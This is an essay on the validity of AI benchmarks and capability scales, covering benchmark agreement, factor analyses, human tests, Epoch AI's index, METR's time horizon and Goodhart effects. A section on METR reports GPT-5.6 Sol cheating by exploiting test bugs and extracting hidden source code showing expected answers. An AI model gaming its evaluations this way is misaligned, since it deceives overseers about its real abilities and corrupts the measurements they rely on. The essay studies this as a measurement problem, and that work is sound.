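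In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2% of the 445 articles compared their benchmark with others for a similar phenomenon, which is necessary to find out whether the tests agree. Only about 41% defined what they measured in a way most researchers would accept, and the rest gave a contested definition or none. Slightly more than half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, for instance that the tasks came from real programming work. And 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most articles could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

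These percentages are not very precise. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues made the comparison by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The team assigned these labels itself, after reading what each benchmark's makers said it measured.

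The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best models all scored close to the maximum. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. One of those, bAbI, had instructions to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two. For example, the correct route from the office to the garden was "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 of these questions wrong.

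They calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The capability benchmarks passed the test of convergence, since reasoning benchmarks tended to agree with one another, as did knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks agreed much less consistently. The correlation between two bias benchmarks, or between two refusal benchmarks, was often near zero or negative, so a company could look good or bad depending on which one it reported.

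The capability benchmarks distinguished poorly between capabilities, though. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Only summarization was distinct from the other capabilities. This pattern is close to the case in the invented table where every correlation is 0.9.

Rankings leave out a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also analysed the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and used the rest to predict whether the hidden ones were correct. They did this once assuming that each model had a single ability for both benchmarks, and once assuming a separate ability for each. They scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, assuming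 separate abilities should raise this score.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two benchmarks for the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helped less when one tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge than when both tested reasoning. This weakens the case for reporting "reasoning" and "knowledge" as different strengths of a model.

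Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Caution alone could explain both results, because it raises the refusal score and lowers the over-refusal score. But the single-ability prediction cannot represent two scores that move in opposite directions, so the large gain for refusal and over-refusal is weak evidence for two traits.

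The disagreement among safety benchmarks does not prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not go together. Two bias benchmarks could likewise be parts of a total score, but then neither part should be reported on its own as "bias".

### A bias benchmark that tracked reasoning

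BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. It can answer John, Maria or "not answerable". The last is correct because the text doesn't indicate who is strong. A model that answers John may have a stereotype about men, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information.

An earlier statistical analysis had grouped BBQ with reasoning tests, so Desai and colleagues checked whether its accuracy score was mislabeled. They took its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The same calculation for Coding 3 in the invented table would give 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70. For BBQ-accuracy the result was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance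 but is fairly small.

Part of the low agreement may also come from the other bias benchmarks, which agree so poorly among themselves that almost any benchmark in the group would have low average agreement with the rest. The wording of the questions is better evidence, since it explains why reasoning should matter. Not every benchmark fails the check. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own label far better than any of the capability labels tested, with results between −0.62 and −0.52.

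Scores on a second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, tracked scores on knowledge benchmarks, with a difference of 0.14. This result is weaker than it looks because Desai and colleagues got the idea from the same correlations they used to test it.

BBQ also produces a bias score, but companies more commonly report the accuracy score, often as the only bias result in their announcements of new models. A higher accuracy score may mean only that the new model is better at spotting unanswerable questions.

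Bias benchmarks also failed Campbell and Fiske's check, which requires different tests of the same bias to agree more than one test's results for different biases. Results on BBQ's gender questions agreed more with results on its race questions than with results on other benchmarks' gender questions. The results therefore depended more on the test's design than on the kind of bias it was meant to measure.

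### Why scores might rise together

A high correlation between two tests has at least three possible explanations. Both tests may depend on the same ability. Larger models may do better at everything. Or the tests may share question formats, scoring methods or material that some developers used in training.

At first, sharing a format seems to predict agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept does. Desai and colleagues examined what predicted agreement between pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Having the same format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for having the same concept. When they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks that use a language model as the judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

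But a language model judged all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning ones, so the calculation can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the concept. The more informative case is the exception, a multiple-choice version of a refusal test, which behaved more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks.

Two benchmarks may agree because a developer trained its model on questions like those in both. This is hard for outsiders to check because they rarely know what a company's training data contained.

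Size is easier to account for, because many developers publish a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The standard formula for the correlation between two tests after removing what a third quantity, *z*, explains is *(r₁₂ − r₁z r₂z) / √((1 − r₁z²)(1 − r₂z²))*. If two tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with size, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and the denominator is 0.64. The remaining correlation is about 0.44, so size would explain only part of the agreement between the tests.

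*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm and film recommendations. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two sets that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

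Earlier researchers had interpreted such correlations as signs of a general ability. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the observed scores. This method extends the reflective model from one hidden attribute to several. Kearns describes a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that one factor accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation. They named this factor "artificial general ability".

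Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a proxy for model size. In his "structured capabilities model", size influences hidden capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with some error in each test. He also replaced the usual straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped one, because scores cannot fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tests in the ordinary analysis, while the three largest factors in his model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He associates the largest with counting and simple parsing, the second with reasoning steps and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third with tracking changes over many steps.

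His own results undermine his conclusion that the general factor was an illusion produced by size. When he used the S-shaped curve and left size out, he got almost the same three shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, so the number of "abilities" found in an analysis can depend on the assumed shape of a curve.

Measures of fit were also mixed, as including size improved the two that reward simplicity but worsened the others. Kearns then tested the model's predictions by holding out one set of tasks at a time. Its average error on the strongest AI models was 1.156, against 1.473 for a rival method that also condenses scores into a few capabilities. It did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637). Using size alone gave an error of 3.561, which suggests that scores on other tests carry information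 about an AI model that its size does not.

The remaining correlation of 0.48 does not prove that there is a common ability. Models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. Many models on the leaderboard that supplied the data are also closely related, so the sample of 4,395 contains far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac had cut a list of 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. All 19 sets used multiple choice, and this shared format could also explain the correlation.

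Size could also produce a common ability, so the two need not be competing explanations of the scores. Years of schooling predict how well people read, and removing the effect of schooling would shrink the correlation between two reading tests, but this wouldn't show that reading ability is a proxy for schooling. To show that size explained the scores instead of an ability, researchers would need to show that size raises scores without raising ability, for example because larger models memorise more test questions.

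### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks borrow their questions from human exams, and Freiesleben's proposal borrows a theory of human abilities. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) argues against this borrowing because a test validated on people has not been validated on models. Such a test may give a model a score even if the model lacks the trait that the test measures in people.

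The statistical version of the argument is about how strongly a trait affects the answer to each test item. Psychologists estimate these effects from a sample of people. When they give the test to a new group, such as speakers of another language, they check whether the trait still affects the answers in the same way, a property called measurement invariance. Without that check, the same score could mean different things in the two groups.

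A model can contradict itself throughout a personality test and still score like a fairly typical person. On one standard questionnaire, people rate themselves from 1 to 5, and the human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Some items point one way ("I am outgoing") and some the other ("I am quiet"), and the scoring reverses the second kind. A model that strongly agrees with everything therefore gets 5 on the first kind and 1 on the second, which averages to 3. Sühr and colleagues report that some fairly large models seem to answer this way.

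The argument rules out assuming that a model's score on a human test means what it would mean for a person. A law examination still shows how many of its questions a model can answer, but not whether the model has the other skills that usually come with a good mark in a person. Sühr and colleagues say nobody can prove that models lack personality or intelligence, and they leave open the option of recalibrating human tests on models.

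Freiesleben reasonably answers that people will hear "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so the human theory is the right one to test first. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into the human abilities described by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. They ended up with their general factor and one other, which mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The leaderboard had few kinds of task, so this is only an early sign that the human theory does not transfer to AI.

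Tests borrowed from psychology could agree perfectly and still all omit the same part of a capability. Psychologists divide theory of mind, the understanding of other minds, into a cognitive part that concerns beliefs and an affective part that concerns feelings. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues observe that most theory-of-mind tests for language models use stories in which a character believes something false, a format from research on children. These tests cover only the cognitive part. Even if they all ranked models in the same order, they would not measure whether any of the models understands that a character is hurt.

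## How much of a capability scale is convention

Tests can rank AI systems in the same order without showing how much better one is than another. To estimate those gaps, researchers combine many results into one number. That number depends partly on how the systems performed and partly on choices by the people who built the scale. They have to choose a curve that converts scores into capability, a rule for what counts as a success, and a weight for each ability. Some of these choices affect only the size of the gaps between systems, but others can reverse their order.

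### From scores to capability

The best models tend to reach nearly full marks on a new benchmark within one to three years, by Epoch AI's reckoning, and after that it can hardly tell them apart. Newer models may also never take the tests that older ones took. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to compare such models anyway. The index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, using this equation:

*score = σ(α(C − D))*

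*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

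The slope depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of about the same difficulty separate models very well, but only models close to that level. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range with less precision.

Nobody knows any of these values in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them all together. According to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These two definitions depend on each other, but models that take several tests link the benchmarks together. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Z scores 50% on a hard one. Model Y takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Y is two units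 above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one. Z is therefore three units above X, though they never took the same test. No set of values fits real scores exactly, so Epoch AI looks for the values that fit best overall.

The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying both by ten while dividing the slopes by ten. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

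The choice of curve matters more. A common alternative to the logistic curve is the normal curve, which adds up the area under a bell shape from left to right. A third option is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The table shows the capability each one assigns to four scores, with a slope of 1 and capability measured from its value at a score of 50%.

| Curve | 50% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% | Step from 99% to 99.9%, divided by step from 50% to 88% |
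|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 1.992 | 4.595 | 6.907 | 1.16 |
| Normal | 0 | 1.175 | 2.326 | 3.090 | 0.65 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.380 | 0.490 | 0.499 | 0.02 |

Suppose one new model raises the best score from 50% to 88%, and a later one raises it from 99% to 99.9%. Under the logistic curve the later advance is slightly bigger than the earlier one. Under the normal curve it is about two thirds as big, and under the straight line it is almost nothing. All three put the models in the same order, because a higher score always means a higher capability. (Across 41 benchmarks with many missing results, two closely matched models might still change places.)

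The S-shaped curves give nearly the same results in the middle of the range. For models X, Y and Z, the gap from X to Y is 2.0 times the gap from Y to Z under the logistic curve and 1.9 times under the normal curve.

Data sometimes show which curve is better. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of chess ratings, which once used the normal curve. That curve implied that weak players would almost never beat strong ones. Weak players won more often than it predicted, so chess moved to the logistic curve. In Epoch AI's data, however, two different curves fit about equally well. In a comparison Lewis cites, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line explained 86.8%.

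More data of the same kind might not help much, because the curves differ most where benchmarks are least reliable. On the 642 tasks of the revised SWE-Bench Pro, going from 99% to 99.9% means solving about six more, and a few faulty tasks could hide the difference.

### What counts as a success

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how long people need for each task, has the model try it, and fits a curve that Lewis writes as follows:

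*chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *α* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. This is Epoch AI's equation with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI has to infer it from models' scores.

For example, a model might have a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of the time adds one unit of difficulty. It would have an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task, 73% for a two-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 27% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

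Fitting one curve to all the tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. Perfect results on the short tasks make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises, as one would expect of a more reliable model. Since making fewer mistakes doesn't make a model less capable, the drop in the 50% horizon is an artefact of the curve.

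Before fitting any curve, METR must mark each run as a success or a failure. This was unusually difficult with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) reported that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

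METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

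Whether cheating counts as success can change the order of models as well as the gaps between them. Under the usual rule, Sol has a time horizon of about 12 hours, which puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out. If Sol's cheating counts as success, its horizon is more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6, although a fair comparison would have to treat any cheating by Opus 4.6 the same way.

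Each rule measures something different. If cheating counts as success, the score shows how often Sol can get its work past the scoring software, which is a real skill but not the one the tasks are supposed to test. The score shows how often Sol does the work as instructed when it is free to look for loopholes if cheating counts as failure. Someone who wants to know what Sol could do if it tried to solve every task honestly has reason to discard the runs where it cheated. Harding and Sharadin would discard them too, since they count only genuine attempts.

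But discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. And if Sol cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is.

METR therefore relied instead on the trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. That judgement makes sense only if Sol has a level of skill that the three figures estimate, well or badly. METR could learn more about that level by closing the loopholes or by rewording the instructions, which it believes also affect how often a model cheats. The rule for success is a convention here mostly because METR doesn't have the evidence those changes would provide.

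### How much each ability counts

Better data would not determine how much memory should count compared with mathematics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, taken mostly from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, and gives each domain 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

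The ten domains can be put into three groups. The group averages below come from the published scores, with 100% as full marks.

| Group | Domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School subjects | General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 60% | 96.7% |
| Memory | Working memory, storing new memories, retrieving old ones | 20% | 26.7% |
| Other abilities | Reasoning, vision, hearing, speed | 7.5% | 50% |

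If all domains have equal weight, the groups count for 30%, 30% and 40% of the total. GPT-5's total is then 0.3 × 96.7 + 0.3 × 26.7 + 0.4 × 50, or 57%. If school subjects count for 60% and the other groups for 20% each, its total is 73.3%. The next table adds an invented model that gets 60% in every domain.

| Weights for school subjects, memory and other abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented model |
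|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% (as published) | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 41.5% | 73.3% | 60% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 25.5% | 45.3% | 60% |

No choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The invented model scores higher than GPT-5 on the published weights but lower when school subjects count for more. So the weights can change which of two systems ranks higher only when each does better than the other in some domain.

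The definition of AGI does not depend on how the domains are weighted, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under any weights. The weights affect only the scores of systems that fall short, so they determine what it means to be 57% of the way to AGI.

The choice of domains affects the definition. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains, including touch and smell, from a standard list of human abilities. If all six were included with the same weight as the others and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators, although they kept vision and hearing.

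They also acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible configurations and warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with no ability to store new memories, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection with a system that scores zero for storing memories but 90% for speed, which alone earns it nine points towards general intelligence.

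Another remedy is to combine the domain scores differently. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati's measure averages over a range of means, from the ordinary one to others that penalize weak domains more than the geometric mean does. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the published 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

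These figures also depend on what replaces a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each one with a tiny positive number that isn't based on any measurement. The geometric mean of GPT-5's published scores is about 15% if that number is one millionth of full marks, and 39% if it is one hundredth.

Fourati supports the new totals by noting that they are close to results on hard reasoning tests, such as GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different percentage. The stronger reason for a strict measure is that a system lacking one ability can't do a job that needs every ability on the list, and an ordinary average doesn't show this.

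The total score is set by agreement, like a poverty line and unlike temperature, because dropping a domain changes what the total measures, and nobody who applies the weights correctly can be wrong about it. They can still be wrong about each domain, such as how well GPT-5 does mathematics.

Epoch AI's index has weights too, although they are harder to see. The statistical fit gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate models best, but people decide which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. In an example it gives, a model could score 160 on the mathematics benchmarks and 155 overall, so adding more mathematics benchmarks would tend to raise that model's overall score. When it launched the index, Epoch AI planned to let users choose their own benchmarks in case they disagreed with its choices.

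Two reasonable scales can treat a missing ability very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a zero for vision because it could not take images. As Lewis understands it, the index leaves out vision benchmarks for models that cannot take images. The zero is more useful to people who need a system to read charts, but it doesn't measure how well the model reasons in text.

### The case against a y-axis

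People often plot such numbers against time and look for changes in the speed of progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also criticises this habit. Lewis argues that it requires an interval scale of capability, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, and that nobody has such a scale.

His argument depends on two links, one from the score to whatever the test measures and the other from there to what people care about. Both links can be loose if we only want to know who is better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. But we could say they are 50% better only if both links were almost as strict as a law of physics. The second link can fail even when the score is a good measurement. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed very well, and faster players are better if all else is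 equal, but doubling a player's speed wouldn't double their ability at football.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one update added more capability (426 minutes) than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). Lewis considers this absurd. The conclusion does not follow if capability is measured by the logarithm of the horizon, because the update is then about 1.3 doublings out of a great many since the first computers.

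He also has a reason to prefer the logarithm. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and a more skilled person is faster at almost everything by a roughly constant factor. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its test-takers on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If METR had used faster people as the standard, every task would have been shorter and every horizon lower. The horizon's doubling time would have stayed about the same, since dividing every horizon by ten doesn't change the growth rate.

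According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a steady rise of ten points a year on the index would correspond to a fourfold rise each year in the time horizon. The same models could produce a straight line on one graph and a steep curve on the other, so the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

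Lewis's most worrying point is that benchmark makers design tests around current models. A test that every model fails, or that every model passes, is useless for comparing them, so benchmark makers design tests that today's models can partly solve. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores would still rise from low to high at the usual pace, and progress would look steady.

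In principle, Epoch AI's equation can detect this, because a narrower benchmark gets a steeper slope. But it can do so only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and differs only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

Lewis applies this to 2024, when progress seemed to speed up on both the index and the time horizon. Developers were starting to release models that reason at length before answering, and benchmark makers were producing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By his calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. METR's tasks have a similar break, where a set of very short software tasks ends and a set of longer ones begins, and the speed-up appears close to it. The two measures may therefore share a distortion,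 in which case their agreement doesn't confirm that progress sped up.

He admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if models really had started to improve faster and the equation had handled the new benchmarks correctly. The suggestion is still worth taking seriously, because the fixed points that made thermometers comparable did not change to suit the thermometers, and AI benchmarks have few such points.

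The argument is strong against claims about capability in general, but much weaker against claims made in a test's own units. The claim that a model's horizon on these tasks doubled depends only on the tasks, the human times assigned to them and a rule for success. Lewis also allows that people can roughly compare some gaps without an interval scale. Most would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, though nobody could say how many times further. He recommends narrower questions with concrete indicators, such as the number of cyberattacks or the price of insurance against them. He says AI measurement might one day have its own version of Thomson's theory of temperature, but he doesn't expect one soon.

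### What Epoch AI and METR claim

Both organisations claim less for their numbers than many people who share the graphs do. Epoch AI says that an index value means nothing by itself and is useful only for comparing models. It warns that specialised models may score low despite being very good in their own field, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks. Because it refits all the data together, a model's value can shift slightly when it adds other models or benchmarks. It calls the work behind the index ["just an early attempt"](S16) to put benchmarks on one scale.

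Lewis rejects the claim that the index is linear, which would in theory make a rise from 100 to 110 as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. As Lewis recounts, the researchers who developed the method had some evidence against this claim. By their calculation, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many people had found the later advance less impressive. They suggested that the models released in between had made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that the researchers had too little data on the older models. Either explanation may be true, but if any mismatch with people's impressions can be explained away, calling the scale linear in impressiveness adds little to the choice of curve.

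This objection does not apply when the index is used only to rank models, for example to check whether a new model is ahead of last year's best. Lewis himself finds that the index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so the broad picture hardly depends on the exact gaps between them.

METR treats horizons above a certain length as unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them, and it said this about the 270-hour figure. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has also published research notes on how modelling assumptions affect its results. Lewis notes that METR has repeatedly said that success on tidy software tasks does not carry over directly to other work. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in an office.

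### Rating the tasks instead of ranking the models

One way to avoid depending on current models is to rate each question's difficulty without using any model's results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with example questions. They then had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and checked its ratings against people's.

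In a well-known puzzle about false beliefs, the solver must say where a child named Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. To rate a model, Zhou and colleagues plot its success against the level of each demand and summarise the results as 18 ability scores. A model that scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale.

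The rubrics also separate sources of difficulty that an ordinary score combines. If a benchmark maker puts ten simple additions into one question and requires all ten answers to be right, more models will fail, although the arithmetic is no harder. ADeLe assigns that question a higher level for volume but the same level for quantitative reasoning.

A model's ability profile doesn't change when other models appear, which is a clear advantage over Epoch AI's index. Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings, with results from 15 models, to predict success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that ability is a natural quantity, but it falls short of a law like Thomson's. The best predictions came from a program trained on the ratings, not from simply comparing each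 ability with each demand.

The list of 18 scales is also a choice. The *ADELE technical blog*, by the same team, defends choosing abilities in advance over extracting them statistically from scores. It argues that researchers can't consistently claim both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their strengths are very uneven. This goes too far, because a model could have three broad abilities and still do oddly well or badly on particular tests. But the blog is right that the abilities extracted statistically depend on which benchmarks are analyzed.

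Researchers can check whether the levels are spaced as intended. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale was supposed to cut the share of the world's population who could answer correctly to a tenth, from roughly 32% at level 1 to 3% at level 2 and 0.3% at level 3. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tested this with results from school assessments and intelligence tests. Each step divided the share by about 32 for volume, about 17 for attention and about 5 for knowledge. For comprehension the figure was close to 1, so people did about as well on the high levels as on the low ones. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions at higher levels came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them for a good estimate.

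By this estimate, "level 3" on one scale is not comparable with "level 3" on another, so a chart of a model's 18 abilities can misrepresent where it is strongest. The corrections are also uncertain, because nobody has tested the whole world and the researchers had language models estimate its results from those of smaller groups. When they checked this method on groups whose true results they knew, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points for one set of intelligence tests but 12 to 16 points for an international school assessment.

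Using humanity as the standard is a convention, which the researchers compare to basing a unit of length on the average foot. But how many people can answer a given question is a matter of fact, and better samples could show that the levels need moving again.

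## How tests change the systems and concepts they measure

Publishing a benchmark can change the next generation of AI models, because developers train for the tasks that bring them attention and customers. It may even change what people mean by a word such as "reasoning". The general name for this is feedback from measurement, and it covers three effects that critics of benchmarks often conflate. First, a score can rise without any rise in ability. Second, developers can build real ability, but only of the kind the test rewards. Third, people can come to use a word to mean whatever the test measures, which is the only one of the three effects that changes the concept.

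### Inflated scores, narrow skills and new meanings

Suppose a coding test consists only of small repairs. A model solves 60% of them, 60% of similar unpublished repairs, and 40% of tasks that require adding a new feature. Its developer then trains a successor in one of two ways.

| Model | Published test | Unpublished repairs | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Successor trained on leaked answers | 90% | 60% | 40% |
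| Successor trained on thousands of similar repairs | 90% | 88% | 40% |

The leaked answers only inflate the score, while practice on similar repairs produces a real skill but does not improve performance on features. A change of meaning would appear in how people talk rather than in this table, for example if customers called the last model an excellent programmer and no longer thought to ask about features.

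Inflated scores are the usual example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each test improves the published results without improving any model.

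Developers can also specialise without cheating. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game between an evaluator, who cares about every task that matters to society but knows only some of them, and a developer, who wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else, so the evaluator can't guarantee the best model for society. Truong and colleagues count this as a form of Goodhart's law too, but it differs from an inflated score because the model does get better at the tested tasks, and a fresh test of the same kind would confirm the improvement.

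They propose keeping the test private and drawing its tasks at random. A developer that can't predict the test does best by training for everything it thinks might come up. Publishing the tasks afterwards gradually removes this incentive. In their model, the upper limit on society's loss grows in proportion to *m/(m + n)*, where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *n* is the number of possible tasks. With 100 possible tasks and five published each week, the limit reaches half its maximum after 20 weeks. These results describe the incentives of an idealised developer, not what any company has done.

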